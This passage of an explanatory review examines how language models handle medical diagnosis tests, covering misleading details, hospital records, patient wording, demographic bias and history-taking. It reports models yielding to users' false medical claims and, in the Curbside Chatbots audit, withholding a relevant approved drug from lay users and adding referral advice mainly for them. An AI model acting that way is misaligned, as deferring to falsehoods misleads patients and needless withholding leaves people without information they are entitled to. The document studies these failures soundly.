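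A larger test of models from the same period gave much less encouraging results. For *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. They started with a large collection of synthetic patients and kept those with two almost equally probable diagnoses. A language model turned each record into a first-person story, which became the control case. It then replaced only the few details that separated the two diagnoses, so that the second diagnosis became correct. The researchers kept a pair only if two of three AI judges agreed that the altered story pointed to the new diagnosis. Four physicians checked a sample of 1,500 pairs and approved 96.1%.

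The main measure is the "bias trap rate", how often a model that got the control case right gives the same diagnosis for the altered case, where that diagnosis is wrong. GPT-5's rate was 51.9%. Out of 100 pairs, it got about 54 control cases right. After the change, it repeated the old diagnosis in 28 of those 54, switched to the correct one in 16, and gave a different wrong diagnosis in 10.

Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models are more prone to the trap, because smaller ones often had lower trap rates. But their figures support another explanation. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much smaller Qwen3-32B all found the new diagnosis in about 29% of the pairs whose control case they had solved. Qwen3-32B had a lower trap rate (43.5%) mainly because more of its wrong answers named a third disease instead of the original diagnosis. Gemini 2.5 Pro did do worse, with a trap rate of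 60.9%, and correctly revised only 20% of its diagnoses.

The test may be unfair. The cases are synthetic, and the researchers chose ones in which the two candidate diseases were nearly tied. Most of the altered story still fits the old diagnosis, so a reader who weighs all the evidence might reasonably stay with it. Physicians answered yes-or-no questions about whether each pair in a sample was sound, but nobody reports giving doctors the cases to diagnose. A doctor choosing at random between the two candidate diseases would have a trap rate of 50%, though this assumes the doctor already knows which two to choose from.

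Gemini 2.5 Pro matched doctors on mARC-QA but fell into most of the traps in MedEinst. My best guess is that the two tests demand different skills. In mARC-QA, the decisive detail often rules out the tempting answer, and longer reasoning helps a model notice the contradiction. In MedEinst, the decisive detail only makes one disease more likely than another, so the model has to judge how much weight to give it. Missed evidence also contributed, since GPT-5 ignored the key symptoms altogether in over 35% of its errors.

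As a remedy, Chen and colleagues put Qwen3-32B inside a program that lists the evidence each candidate disease should produce and marks down candidates when that evidence is missing. The share of pairs with both cases right rose from 11.9% to 19.9%, and to 24.2% once the program could also draw on cases it had worked through earlier. Those earlier cases came from the same source as the test, so the second gain may not transfer to other patients.

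A misleading detail can also be false. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a test of 10,932 questions on which average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0% when the question included a plausible falsehood. They also cite work in which researchers planted an invented laboratory value, physical sign or disease in a prompt, and models elaborated on it in 50% to 82% of cases. In mARC-QA, by contrast, the correct answer requires the model to accept that Nobrain syndrome exists. A model that learned to challenge every unfamiliar disease would do better on the planted falsehoods but might do worse on mARC-QA.

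### Familiar questions with a new answer

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", leaving the patient descriptions unchanged. They kept the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that the new option was correct. Six models answered both the original and altered versions, with instructions to reason step by step.

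| Model | Original questions | Changed questions | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 9 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o | 85.3–92.6% | 48.5–61.8% | 26–37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38 |

Three models share a row because the article's text and table are inconsistent about which result belongs to which model. Scores fell least for the two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which fits the later mARC-QA results. The estimates are rough because they are based on 68 questions, and DeepSeek-R1's 9-point drop could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 19 points.

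Bedi and colleagues interpret the drops in score as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning. That is probably part of the explanation, since a model that had worked out the right treatment should notice when it is missing from the list. But the changed questions are also harder, because a test-taker has to be confident enough to reject every other option instead of just picking the best one. Test-takers may also have learned that "none of the other answers" is usually wrong. Doctors did not take either version, so nobody knows how many points they would have lost.

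All six models date from 2024 or early 2025. In the closest evidence from 2026, Warner and colleagues found that shuffling the answer options and adding a wrong one lowered many models' scores, so newer models still have the problem to some extent.

### How far a new fact should move a judgement

Doctors have to judge how much each new piece of information should change their mind, which most exam questions don't test. Medical teachers test this with script concordance tests. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) recommends them for ambiguous situations where ordinary exams do badly. A question about the breathless woman might read: you are considering a heart attack, and you learn that her first electrocardiogram is normal. Is a heart attack now much less likely, somewhat less likely, unchanged, somewhat more likely or much more likely?

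The score for each answer depends on how many members of a panel of experienced doctors chose it. Suppose six of ten panel members say "somewhat less likely", three say "unchanged" and one says "much less likely". In the usual scoring, the most popular answer earns a full point, "unchanged" earns half a point, and "much less likely" earns a sixth. Such questions are worth taking seriously because, by Bayes' rule, a finding that is equally common in people with and without the disease should leave the probability of disease unchanged, however striking the finding sounds.

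McCoy and colleagues published 750 of these questions in *NEJM AI* in 2025, drawn from ten collections in several countries. The human results come from 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified specialists). According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary for clinicians, o3 scored highest of ten models at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1%. Models matched or outperformed students on several of the exams but didn't reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

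Experts disagree with each other on these questions and rarely score close to 100%, so o3's score of 67.8% does not mean that it got a third of them wrong. *The script concordance test in radiation oncology* (Lambert, Gagnon and colleagues, 2009) reported average scores of 51.6 for students, 71.2 for residents and 76.7 for specialists on a different test of this type. If the scales are at all comparable, the best model scored somewhere near a resident.

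The models' mistakes were consistent: they chose extreme answers too often, and they often changed their answers when a new fact should have made no difference. Some of that may be a difference in style, since scoring against a cautious panel gives lower scores to anyone more decisive. But changing a diagnosis because of an irrelevant fact is an error, and a talkative patient would trigger it repeatedly.

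The summary suggests that training models to reason step by step may make them less flexible under uncertainty, but the evidence is mixed. In the preprint *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, GPT-4o beat the reasoning model o1-preview by 63.6% to 58.5%, but o3, also a reasoning model, came first in the published study. These models are from 2025 or earlier. The improvement on mARC-QA doesn't show that newer models would do better here, because noticing that a patient has no brain is different from judging how much weight to give a normal heart tracing.

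### Gradual or sudden decline

ChatGPT's top-5 accuracy in the Japanese study fell from 83% to 44%, 25% and 17% as the cases became less typical. The decline looks gradual, but each grade had so few cases that a sharp drop between the first two grades can't be ruled out. The other tests compare only two versions of a question, so they can't show whether accuracy declines gradually, but they do show that a very small edit can greatly reduce it. Llama 3.3 70B lost almost half of its correct answers when one option was changed.

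Some of the decline is ordinary difficulty. On the 20 mARC-QA questions that most of the five physicians got wrong, the physicians averaged 36%, against 73% on the rest. Claude 4.1 Opus was reliably right on 55% of those 20 questions and reliably wrong on 25%, and its answers to the others varied too much to tell. Shidara and colleagues take this as evidence that strong models can avoid traps that catch people. It is some evidence, but selecting questions that most physicians missed biases the comparison against them. The more useful finding is that physicians and models fail on partly different questions, so each could catch some of the other's mistakes.

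Brittle models can also fail without warning, though newer models have improved on this. Both mARC-QA studies measured a model's confidence by asking it each question 15 times, with the patient's age changed by a few days, and counting how often the answers agreed. The 2024 models tended to repeat their wrong answers, so by this measure they were much too confident. In the 2026 study, agreement was a better guide to whether an answer was right, although smaller models were still overconfident. A hospital could ask a model the same question several times and send the case to a doctor whenever the answers differ, but someone at home who asks only once can't tell whether repeated answers would agree.

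## Real hospital records instead of edited cases

The atypical cases and altered questions were still written for a reader to solve. Hospital records, by contrast, build up during a patient's care as nurses, doctors and laboratory machines add to them, and much of what they add has no bearing on the diagnosis.

Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, built a test from the records of 2,400 people who came to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston with acute abdominal pain. Each had one of four diseases: appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall) or pancreatitis (an inflamed pancreas). A vignette about any of these would mention a handful of results that point to the diagnosis, but the records contain an average of 58 laboratory results per patient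 and nearly as many chest X-rays as abdominal CT scans.

Results also appear in the order the hospital produced them, regardless of importance. Some tests in the database were not linked to their hospital stay, and many operations appeared only in the free text of the discharge summary. The notes contain so many American abbreviations that the researchers spelled them out for the German doctors who took part. A result may also be missing because nobody ordered the test, which is a clue to what the treating doctor suspected.

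### Four causes of abdominal pain

Each model first received the history of present illness, the doctor's account of how the complaint developed. It could then request a physical examination, particular laboratory tests or a type of scan, and a program returned that part of the record. Once the model had enough information, it gave a diagnosis and a treatment plan. In a second version of the test, the model received all the relevant facts at once and only had to give a diagnosis.

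The researchers could not test GPT-4 because the data-use rules barred them from sending records to outside companies. Instead, they used five open models built on Meta's Llama 2, which scores 58.4% on MedQA, just below the usual pass mark.

Four hospital doctors read 80 of the cases with all the facts supplied. The researchers mixed in patients with other conditions, such as a hernia, so the doctors wouldn't notice that the same four diseases kept coming up. The three German residents averaged 87.5%, and an American doctor with 29 years' experience scored 92.5%. The models were 16 to 25 points behind the doctors' average. Most models matched the doctors on appendicitis, so the gap came mainly from cholecystitis and diverticulitis. For most cholecystitis patients, one model, Meditron, gave gallstones as the diagnosis and didn't mention the inflammation.

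Accuracy fell by another 11 to 13 percentage points when the models had to request the facts themselves. The best of the three models that could request them dropped from 67.8% to 54.9%. The models often skipped steps that clinical guidelines require. The guidelines for all four diseases recommend a physical examination, preferably first, but WizardLM requested one for only 64% of patients. Of the patients with pancreatitis, OASST ordered pancreatic enzyme tests for 56.5% and diagnosed 44.1%. Treatment advice was worst for the sickest patients. Llama 2 Chat almost always recommended removing an inflamed appendix, but the models rarely recommended removing part of a perforated colon.

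The models also misread numbers. The researchers gave them test results with their normal ranges and asked whether each result was low, normal or high. Llama 2 Chat correctly classified 26.5% of the low results and WizardLM 24.1% of the high ones, both below the third that random guessing would get right.

The order of the facts also affected the models' accuracy. Hager and colleagues normally presented the examination first, then the laboratory results, then the scans. Rearranging the same facts changed Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis by up to 18 points. The other two models' accuracy changed by at most 5 and 8 points. The best order differed by disease, so a doctor would already need to suspect the right diagnosis to know how to arrange the record.

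Giving the models less information often made them more accurate. Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis rose by 21.6 points when it was given only the history and laboratory results, and its accuracy on cholecystitis rose by 18.5 points when it was given only the history and radiology reports. Part of the reason may be that these models could take in only about 2,400 words at a time, so the program had them summarise longer records. But the average case filled only about half of that space, so the models probably also had trouble picking out what mattered.

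The test can't measure false alarms, because every patient had one of the four diseases. A model that always answered "appendicitis" would score 100% on the appendicitis cases.

### Emergency patients at three points in a visit

Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), who tested o1-preview on case conferences, also ran an experiment with real emergency cases. Their *Science* paper, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, covers 76 patients from the same Boston hospital. The researchers chose patients at random from a two-week period, considering only those admitted to a general ward or intensive care, according to the preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*.

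The researchers copied each patient's record as it stood at three points: after triage by a nurse, after an emergency doctor's assessment, and after admission. From the same text, OpenAI's o1 and two specialists in internal medicine each listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other doctors marked the lists without being told who had written them, and almost always said they couldn't tell. A list counted as correct if it included the final diagnosis or something very close to it.

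| Point in the visit | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse's triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 was right about 51 of the 76 patients, compared with 42 and 38 for the two doctors. By admission, it was right about only two more patients than the better doctor. The differences were statistically significant only at the first two points of assessment.

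The triage result is the most informative of the three because the later records included the treating doctors' reasoning. By the time of admission, the record contained an assessment and a plan, so a reader could score well by repeating the treating doctors' conclusions. Even the triage record included the nurse's presumptive diagnosis. These clues helped the two doctors as much as they helped o1, so they do not explain o1's lead, but they inflate everyone's scores.

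Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that "it works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department". That fairly describes how o1 handled the text, but neither o1 nor the two doctors saw the patients. Brodeur and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. They note that emergency doctors spend much of their effort deciding how urgent a case is, where the patient should go next and what immediate treatment to give, none of which the experiment scored.

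It also did not test whether o1 catches the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. The study tested that on 18 teaching cases from NEJM Healer, a set of virtual patients. For each case, doctors had already agreed on a list of dangerous conditions to consider. Given only the opening facts, o1-preview named a median of 92% of these conditions, but in about a quarter of the cases it named 62% or fewer. It did not do significantly better than GPT-4, residents or fully qualified doctors, although with 18 cases only a large difference would have shown up.

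### Why the results differ

The models did much worse than doctors in the first study, but o1 did better than doctors in the second, probably mainly because the models had improved. *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on the same 2,400 patients and again made them request the facts. Llama 3.3 reached 75.0%, compared with 45.5% for Llama 2 Chat, a model of the same size. The best model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 78.0%. The comparison is rough because the newer averages count every patient equally, and 40% of the patients had appendicitis, the easiest of the four diseases. The newer models were also better at reading laboratory values, but even the best of them misclassified about one in seven, while a few lines of ordinary code would classify them all correctly.

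Reasoning models were not clearly better at this task, and one of them, o3-mini, came last at 61.6%. A system that combined the best model for each step, using one to request tests, another to read the results and a third to make the diagnosis, scored only 67.7%, while a different combination reached 77.4%.

The scoring also differed. Hager and colleagues accepted only the first diagnosis a model named, while Brodeur and colleagues gave credit if any of five diagnoses was correct. *BRIDGE* (2025) makes the Boston abdominal cases easier still by having models choose one of the four diseases.

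Finally, o1 never had to gather any facts, because nurses and doctors had already questioned and examined the patients and ordered the tests. The Llama 2 models lost 11 to 13 points when they had to request information themselves, and we can't tell from Brodeur's experiment how much o1 would have lost.

Models may no longer have to lose accuracy this way. *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DxEvolve, a program that requests tests one at a time. On the 80 cases that the four doctors had read, its best version scored 90.4% and the doctors scored 88.8%. However, DxEvolve could look up lessons from other patients in the same collection, each of whom had one of the same four diseases. The doctors had no such notes and did not know that there were only four diseases to find. DxEvolve also beat Hager's procedure on records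 from a Chinese hospital, including for two diseases that its lessons did not cover, so not everything it had learned was specific to one hospital.

### Harmful recommendations

A model can name the right disease and still give dangerous advice. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested this in *First, do NOHARM* with electronic consultations, in which a primary-care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient and the specialist reads the record and replies. They have since rerun the test on 2026 models.

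In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer had a severe reaction five days after an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. Her skin turned blue and her blood pressure became unstable. She has since recovered and wants to continue treatment, with the next dose due in two weeks. GPT-5.5 recommended holding the dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended going ahead with a slower infusion and preventive drugs. Wu and colleagues present Gemini's answer as the weaker one.

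The benchmark has 100 cases like this, ten from each of ten specialties. At least three doctors rated each of 4,249 possible actions by how much it would help or harm the patient. A model can therefore err by recommending something harmful (commission) or by leaving out something important (omission). An error counted as severe only if all the raters agreed that it was.

The models made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Four tools made for clinicians, which search medical sources before answering, had the lowest error rates. For comparison, Wu and colleagues scored an imaginary adviser who recommended nothing and so made a potentially severe error in 37% of cases. Even the worst model was better than no advice, though a patient's real alternative is usually a doctor. Wu and colleagues also tested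 doctors with and without a model's help.

These percentages are not rates of injury. The marking program often counted a step as missing when the model implied it without stating it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. A doctor might well fill those gaps, but the danger is greater if the doctor assumes the plan is complete, because a missing step is harder to notice than a wrong one.

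Specialists also approved ten changes to each case that should not affect the advice, such as adding a past illness. Every model did worse on the changed versions, and the specialised clinical tools' scores fell less than those of the general-purpose models. But Wu and colleagues plotted each model's worst score as they added versions. That score would fall somewhat even if the text stayed the same, because a model's answers vary from run to run.

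The cases are edited records. Doctors changed details such as ages, laboratory values and medication lists to protect patients' privacy, and specialists adjusted the recommendations or added missing facts in 61% of cases. A real consultation might give a model less information than these cases do.

### What past records cannot test

Researchers have to clean hospital records before using them because the text may contain the diagnosis. Hager and colleagues masked the names of the diseases, removed the radiologists' conclusions and excluded patients whose history already named the disease. Even so, 83% of the radiologists' reports on the appendicitis patients described the appendix as dilated, enlarged or filled with fluid, so an expert had already interpreted much of the evidence. *Learning to Make Rare and Complex Diagnoses With Generative AI Assistance*, which used 15 hospital cases, warns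 that a discharge summary can make the diagnosis obvious even after cleaning. The histories in Hager's test also came from discharge summaries, which doctors complete once they know the diagnosis.

If a model requested a scan that wasn't in the patient's record, the program prompted it to choose something else, which steered it towards the tests that the real doctors had thought worthwhile. Hager and colleagues also left out patients with no physical examination, laboratory tests or abdominal scan on file, so the evaluation excludes the least complete records.

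A past record also cannot show what would have happened if someone had followed the model's advice. Brodeur's experiment excluded all patients the emergency department sent home, including any sent home by mistake. According to *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, studies of language models on children's and surgical records rely almost entirely on past notes, and hardly any test the models in a working clinic.

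Most importantly, a clinician has already decided what to write down. A note might read "periumbilical pain, now RLQ", meaning pain that began around the navel and moved to the lower right of the belly. The patient may at first have said only that his stomach had hurt since last night. When the doctor asked him to point to the pain, he may have mentioned that it had moved.

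## How the wording of a patient's message changes the advice

Patients who write to a chatbot describe their symptoms in their own words. No doctor turns "my belly's been killing me since last night" into "periumbilical pain", and two people with the same illness will describe it differently. In Bean and colleagues' study, two lay users sent nearly identical messages and got opposite advice. One pair of messages can't show that the wording caused the difference, though, because a model can answer the same message differently each time.

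### Counting changed advice

Researchers separate these two causes with a counterfactual method. They take a patient's message, keep the medical facts the same, change something that should not matter, such as the spelling, and count how often the advice changes:

change rate = messages whose advice changed ÷ all messages

They also send the original message a second time and subtract the change rate of this repeat:

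net change = change rate after rewording − change rate on repeating the original

In an invented example, a model reads 100 messages and decides whether each patient can manage at home. When it reads the same messages again, 10 answers change, five towards home care and five away from it. When it reads reworded messages, 18 answers differ from the first run, 12 towards home care and six away. Rewording changes eight more answers than rereading does, seven more towards home care and one more away.

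The subtraction is necessary, but it can hide an effect in borderline cases. Say the model recommends home care with probability p for the original message and q for the reworded one. Two runs on the original disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). A run on the original and a run on the reworded message disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the first from the second gives a net change of

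(q − p)(1 − 2p)

The net change is the share of answers that differ after rewording, minus the share that differ when the same message is run twice. If rewording raises the probability of home care from 10% to 30%, the net change is 16 points, close to the true difference of 20. If it raises the probability from 50% to 90%, the net change is zero, because the original answers were evenly split and half would differ on a rerun anyway. Counting only changes towards home care largely avoids this problem. The net rate is then (1 − p)(q − p), where p and q are the probabilities before and after rewording. In the second case, this gives 20 points.

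### Typing errors, stray spaces and "Oh god"

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, applied this method to about 200 messages. Some were posts from a Reddit forum where doctors answer questions, and the rest were invented messages from cancer patients, each with a short medical summary. The researchers left out cases in which the patient's gender mattered medically.

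In one case, a 51-year-old woman is taking two immunotherapy drugs after surgery for melanoma, a skin cancer. She has had a rash on her arms and legs for a few days and asks whether it is a side effect or something else to worry about. The uncertain version of her message adds "I think" and "perhaps", and the dramatic one begins "Oh god". For other versions, a program put everything in capitals or lower case, changed full stops to exclamation marks, inserted or replaced letters at 3% of positions, or added stray spaces and line breaks. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, changed the tone and swapped or removed the gender markers.

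GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and the medical model Palmyra-Med then answered the messages as if they were the patient's doctor. Llama 3 8B extracted from each free-text answer whether the patient was told to manage at home, to see a clinician, or to get a test, referral or other medical resource. Doctors had also answered some of the messages, and their answers served as the reference.

The table shows the results for managing at home, in points above the variation between repeated runs.

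| Change to the message | Answers that changed | Moved to home care | Wrongly moved to home care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
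| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

Every rewording changed the advice more often than repeating the original message did, and dramatic language changed it most. Every rewording except the typing errors also moved a statistically significant number of patients towards home care. Answers about whether to see a clinician changed less, by 1 to 5 points.

The advice moved towards more care as well as less. If the rates in the first two columns are out of the same number of messages, as the definitions suggest, most of the extra changes after uncertain language and typing errors were towards more care. That would explain why overall accuracy did not fall. Overall accuracy hides the harm because it counts telling a sick person to stay at home as no worse than telling a healthy person to see a doctor.

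Under most rewordings, the models changed their advice about seeing a clinician more often for women than for men, and more often wrongly stopped recommending a visit for women. After the researchers added stray spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients. When asked whether patients could manage at home, the models changed their answers more often for men, but wrongly switched their advice to home care for more women.

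These gaps are weaker evidence than the table, because the men and the women wrote different messages about different illnesses. The gender-swapped messages are a fairer test, but the published rate combines messages changed from male to female with those changed from female to male.

The researchers also removed the gender markers and asked each model to guess the patient's gender. The best model was right 55% of the time, barely better than chance, yet the advice still differed between patients a model guessed were male and those it guessed were female. This difference may reflect how ill the patients were. Among the cancer patients, GPT-4 recommended urgent action only for those it had guessed were men, so its guesses seem to have depended on the medical content.

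For the conversation experiment, the researchers used 1,333 exam-style and skin-disease vignettes, and GPT-4 played the patient. They applied seven of the changes, leaving out the two tones because clinicians had written the vignettes. Diagnostic accuracy fell by an average of 7.6 points in conversations of several turns and by 7.5 points when the models read the whole vignette, which gives little support to Gourabathina and colleagues' conclusion that conversation amplifies the problem. Every kind of change lowered accuracy by a similar amount, between 5 and 9 points. Lower-case letters and missing gender markers are unlikely to have the same effect by chance, so some of the loss may come from a step that all the changes had in common.

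### Does a doctor's advice change too?

A change of advice is not always a mistake, because some wording carries medical information. Someone who writes "I think I have a rash, maybe" may be unsure, and "Oh god" may mean that the rash looks alarming. Garbled typing can be a symptom, since a stroke can affect the ability to write. A patient's sex changes the base rate of many diseases that affect both sexes, such as gallstones, and a filter that removes only cases about pregnancy or prostate cancer will leave these cases in.

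To check whether a rewording matters medically, researchers can give it to clinicians too. If the clinicians also change their advice, the new wording probably contained relevant information. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 36 medical students and four models answered the same three questions about 800 versions of cases. The models changed their answers more than the students did when the gender or tone changed, but the students were more sensitive to format. When they read a conversation or a summary generated by GPT-4 instead of the original vignette, the students recommended more home care and fewer tests, while the models' advice hardly changed. It isn't clear that the models were right to keep the same advice, because a summary can leave out or play down a fact that should affect it.

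Students are a limited standard for comparison, and these students often disagreed with each other. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited ten doctors with an average of 12 years' experience. Three doctors answered each version of a case, and no doctor saw two versions of the same case. The majority answer on the original case was the reference. GPT-4o matched it 91.7% of the time, and the doctors matched it 90.5% of the time. The doctors' score is inflated because their own votes set the reference.

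Dramatic language lowered GPT-4o's score by 10 points and that of Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller open model, by 16. MedGemma, Google's medical model, had the lowest score on the original cases, but its score never fell by more than 4 points. A hospital that chose a model by its score on the original cases would not have picked the most stable one.

The researchers repeated the analysis using only the cases in which the doctors' majority view stayed the same after rewording. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B lost about 3.5 points on these, while Qwen2.5-32B lost 13 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1 lost 14. The doctors' average barely moved, largely because of how the cases were selected, but the models' losses show advice changing where most doctors saw no reason to change it. A yes-or-no answer can still hide a real difference, because two versions of a message may both call for a clinic visit, one this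 afternoon and the other next month.

In this study, the models recommended unnecessary care more often than doctors did, and rewording often made this worse. The 2025 study focused on patients wrongly sent home. It used different models, which gave their advice in free text that another model then converted to yes or no. The 2025 paper also warned against expecting any particular change to push advice reliably in one direction. Both studies support the claim that wording can change the advice, but a patient can't use either to predict which way a spelling mistake will push it.

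### The patient's race, income and housing

Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency-department cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's social and demographic description. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises the results from more than 1.7 million answers. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental health assessment more often when the patient was described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients. They recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as having high incomes. All nine models showed these patterns.

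Some of these differences could be justified. A homeless patient can't rest at home, so a doctor may have good reason to keep him in hospital. Higher rates of depression in a group could justify asking a few more of its members about their mood, but hardly a sixfold difference among people with the same symptoms. There is no obvious medical reason for a rich patient to need more scans.

The direction of the bias depends on the model and the task. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* tested three Chinese models, Baichuan, Qwen and Ernie. Qwen more often recommended transferring uninsured patients and rated women as needing less pain medication. Correcting for one known bias would therefore not make a different model fair, or even make the same model fair on another task.

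Models cope well with some other changes in their input. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, a study of emergency triage, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) found that language models handled missing data and unfamiliar kinds of patients better than conventional machine-learning programs did.

### False details

A patient's message can also contain something untrue. Sivanathan and colleagues cite tests with planted falsehoods, but these tests do not show whether a model that accepts a falsehood lacks the knowledge to spot it or has the knowledge and defers to the user.

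*Why LLMs Give In* (2026) helps to distinguish errors caused by missing medical knowledge from errors caused by yielding to the user. In one arm, the user starts by stating a false medical claim and asks whether it is correct. In the other, the user first asks a plain question, then disputes the answer and puts forward the false claim. The user may offer no support, cite an invented journal article, or claim that several experts and a new guideline agree. If the model answers the plain question correctly but then gives way to an unsupported objection, lack of knowledge doesn't explain the error. Giving way to the invented guideline is more understandable, because guidelines do change and a model without a search tool can't look this one up.

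*MedDialBench* (2026) uses simulated patients who sometimes invent symptoms. One had neuroleptic malignant syndrome, a dangerous reaction to antipsychotic drugs that causes fever, rigid muscles and confusion, but also made up a pounding headache, a sore neck and diarrhoea. Four of the five models diagnosed meningitis. That is a reasonable diagnosis for someone with a fever, a headache and a sore neck, and a doctor might have made the same mistake. The best safeguard would have been to ask which medicines the patient was taking, since an antipsychotic would have raised the possibility of a drug reaction.

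Real patients and their families are more likely to slightly misrepresent symptoms than to invent them. A test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot, included relatives who played down the symptoms.

### A clinician, a relative or the patient

Who is asking can matter as much as how they write. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), Flathers, Noorily and colleagues wrote 19 mental-health vignettes in three versions: a clinician describing a patient, a caregiver describing a relative, and a person describing themselves. The clinician's note on depression begins "Moderate major depressive disorder: low mood, anhedonia [loss of pleasure], low energy", while the patient writes, "Ive been really depressed for like 4 months now."

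Each version came with five questions. One was an open question about what the model would recommend, and the others asked about medication, therapy, procedures and apps. The researchers asked 41 models every combination three times, producing 35,055 answers. One of the 41, GPT-5.6 Luna, then listed the treatments in every answer, including its own, and noted whether the answer recommended each one.

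The clearest difference concerned binge-eating disorder. Lisdexamfetamine, a stimulant, is the only drug that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved for it. When the question was open, the models recommended the drug in 92% of answers to clinicians, 36% of answers to caregivers and 18% of answers to patients. When the question was specifically about medication, the figures were 91%, 83% and 79%. The models could therefore recommend the drug to lay users, but often didn't unless asked about medication.

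Models that left lisdexamfetamine out of their advice to patients still rated it highly in a separate task. In that task, 29 of the models rated treatments from −3 (harmful) to +3 (excellent). The 20 of these that never mentioned the drug to patients on the open question rated it +2.2 for the patient's version and +2.0 for the clinician's.

The models also gave clinicians more detail. When they mentioned adding an antipsychotic to treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, they gave a dose in 80 of 211 mentions to clinicians but only 4 of 82 to lay users. They advised lay users to consult a professional in 95% of answers, compared with 66% for clinicians. Both percentages are probably a little high, because human coders found such advice less often than GPT-5.6 Luna did, but every model gave it more often to lay users.

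Experts disagree about many of these treatments, so Flathers and colleagues didn't set reference answers, and the audit measures differences rather than mistakes. Some of the caution towards lay users looks sensible. Models rated lisdexamfetamine below zero for anorexia, bulimia and bipolar disorder, and a person who describes losing control over food may have one of these conditions. But someone who has never heard of the drug can't ask about it, and may leave the conversation without learning that a treatment exists.

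The audit varied the wording along with the identity of the writer, so its results don't show how much of the difference comes from who is asking. The clinician's version named the diagnosis in all 17 vignettes that described a disorder, the patient's version in seven and the caregiver's in six. The patient's version also had spelling mistakes and missing apostrophes. A cleaner experiment would keep the sentences the same, including the diagnosis, and change only whether the writer is a nurse, a brother or the patient.

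The audit is nevertheless the strongest evidence on 2026 models. Its 41 models include GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.6. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, told lay users to consult a professional in all of its answers, but clinicians in only 72%. The experiments on tone, typing errors and gender used models from 2025 or earlier, even though *Sense and Sensitivity* came out in September 2026. Wu and colleagues' test of harmful advice is the closest to a repeat of those experiments on 2026 models, but it added irrelevant changes to doctors' written consultations, so it provides little evidence about the effect of a patient's spelling or tone.

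## Getting the facts by asking questions

History-taking starts with the opening complaint, continues with the questions that best separate its possible causes, and ends when further answers are unlikely to change the advice. Much of diagnosis happens at this stage. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 outpatient study in which the diagnosis made after the referral letter and history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients.

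### Choosing the next question

One test case by Hua and colleagues opens with the message "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". The patient turns out to have diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection, which can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood.

Suppose 1,000 people send this message and the adviser can ask about either a severe one-sided headache or insulin. All the numbers in this example are invented.

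| Group | Stomach infection | Migraine | Ketoacidosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 800 | 190 | 10 |
| Headache: yes | 80 | 152 | 1 |
| Headache: no | 720 | 38 | 9 |
| Takes insulin: yes | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| Takes insulin: no | 792 | 188 | 1 |

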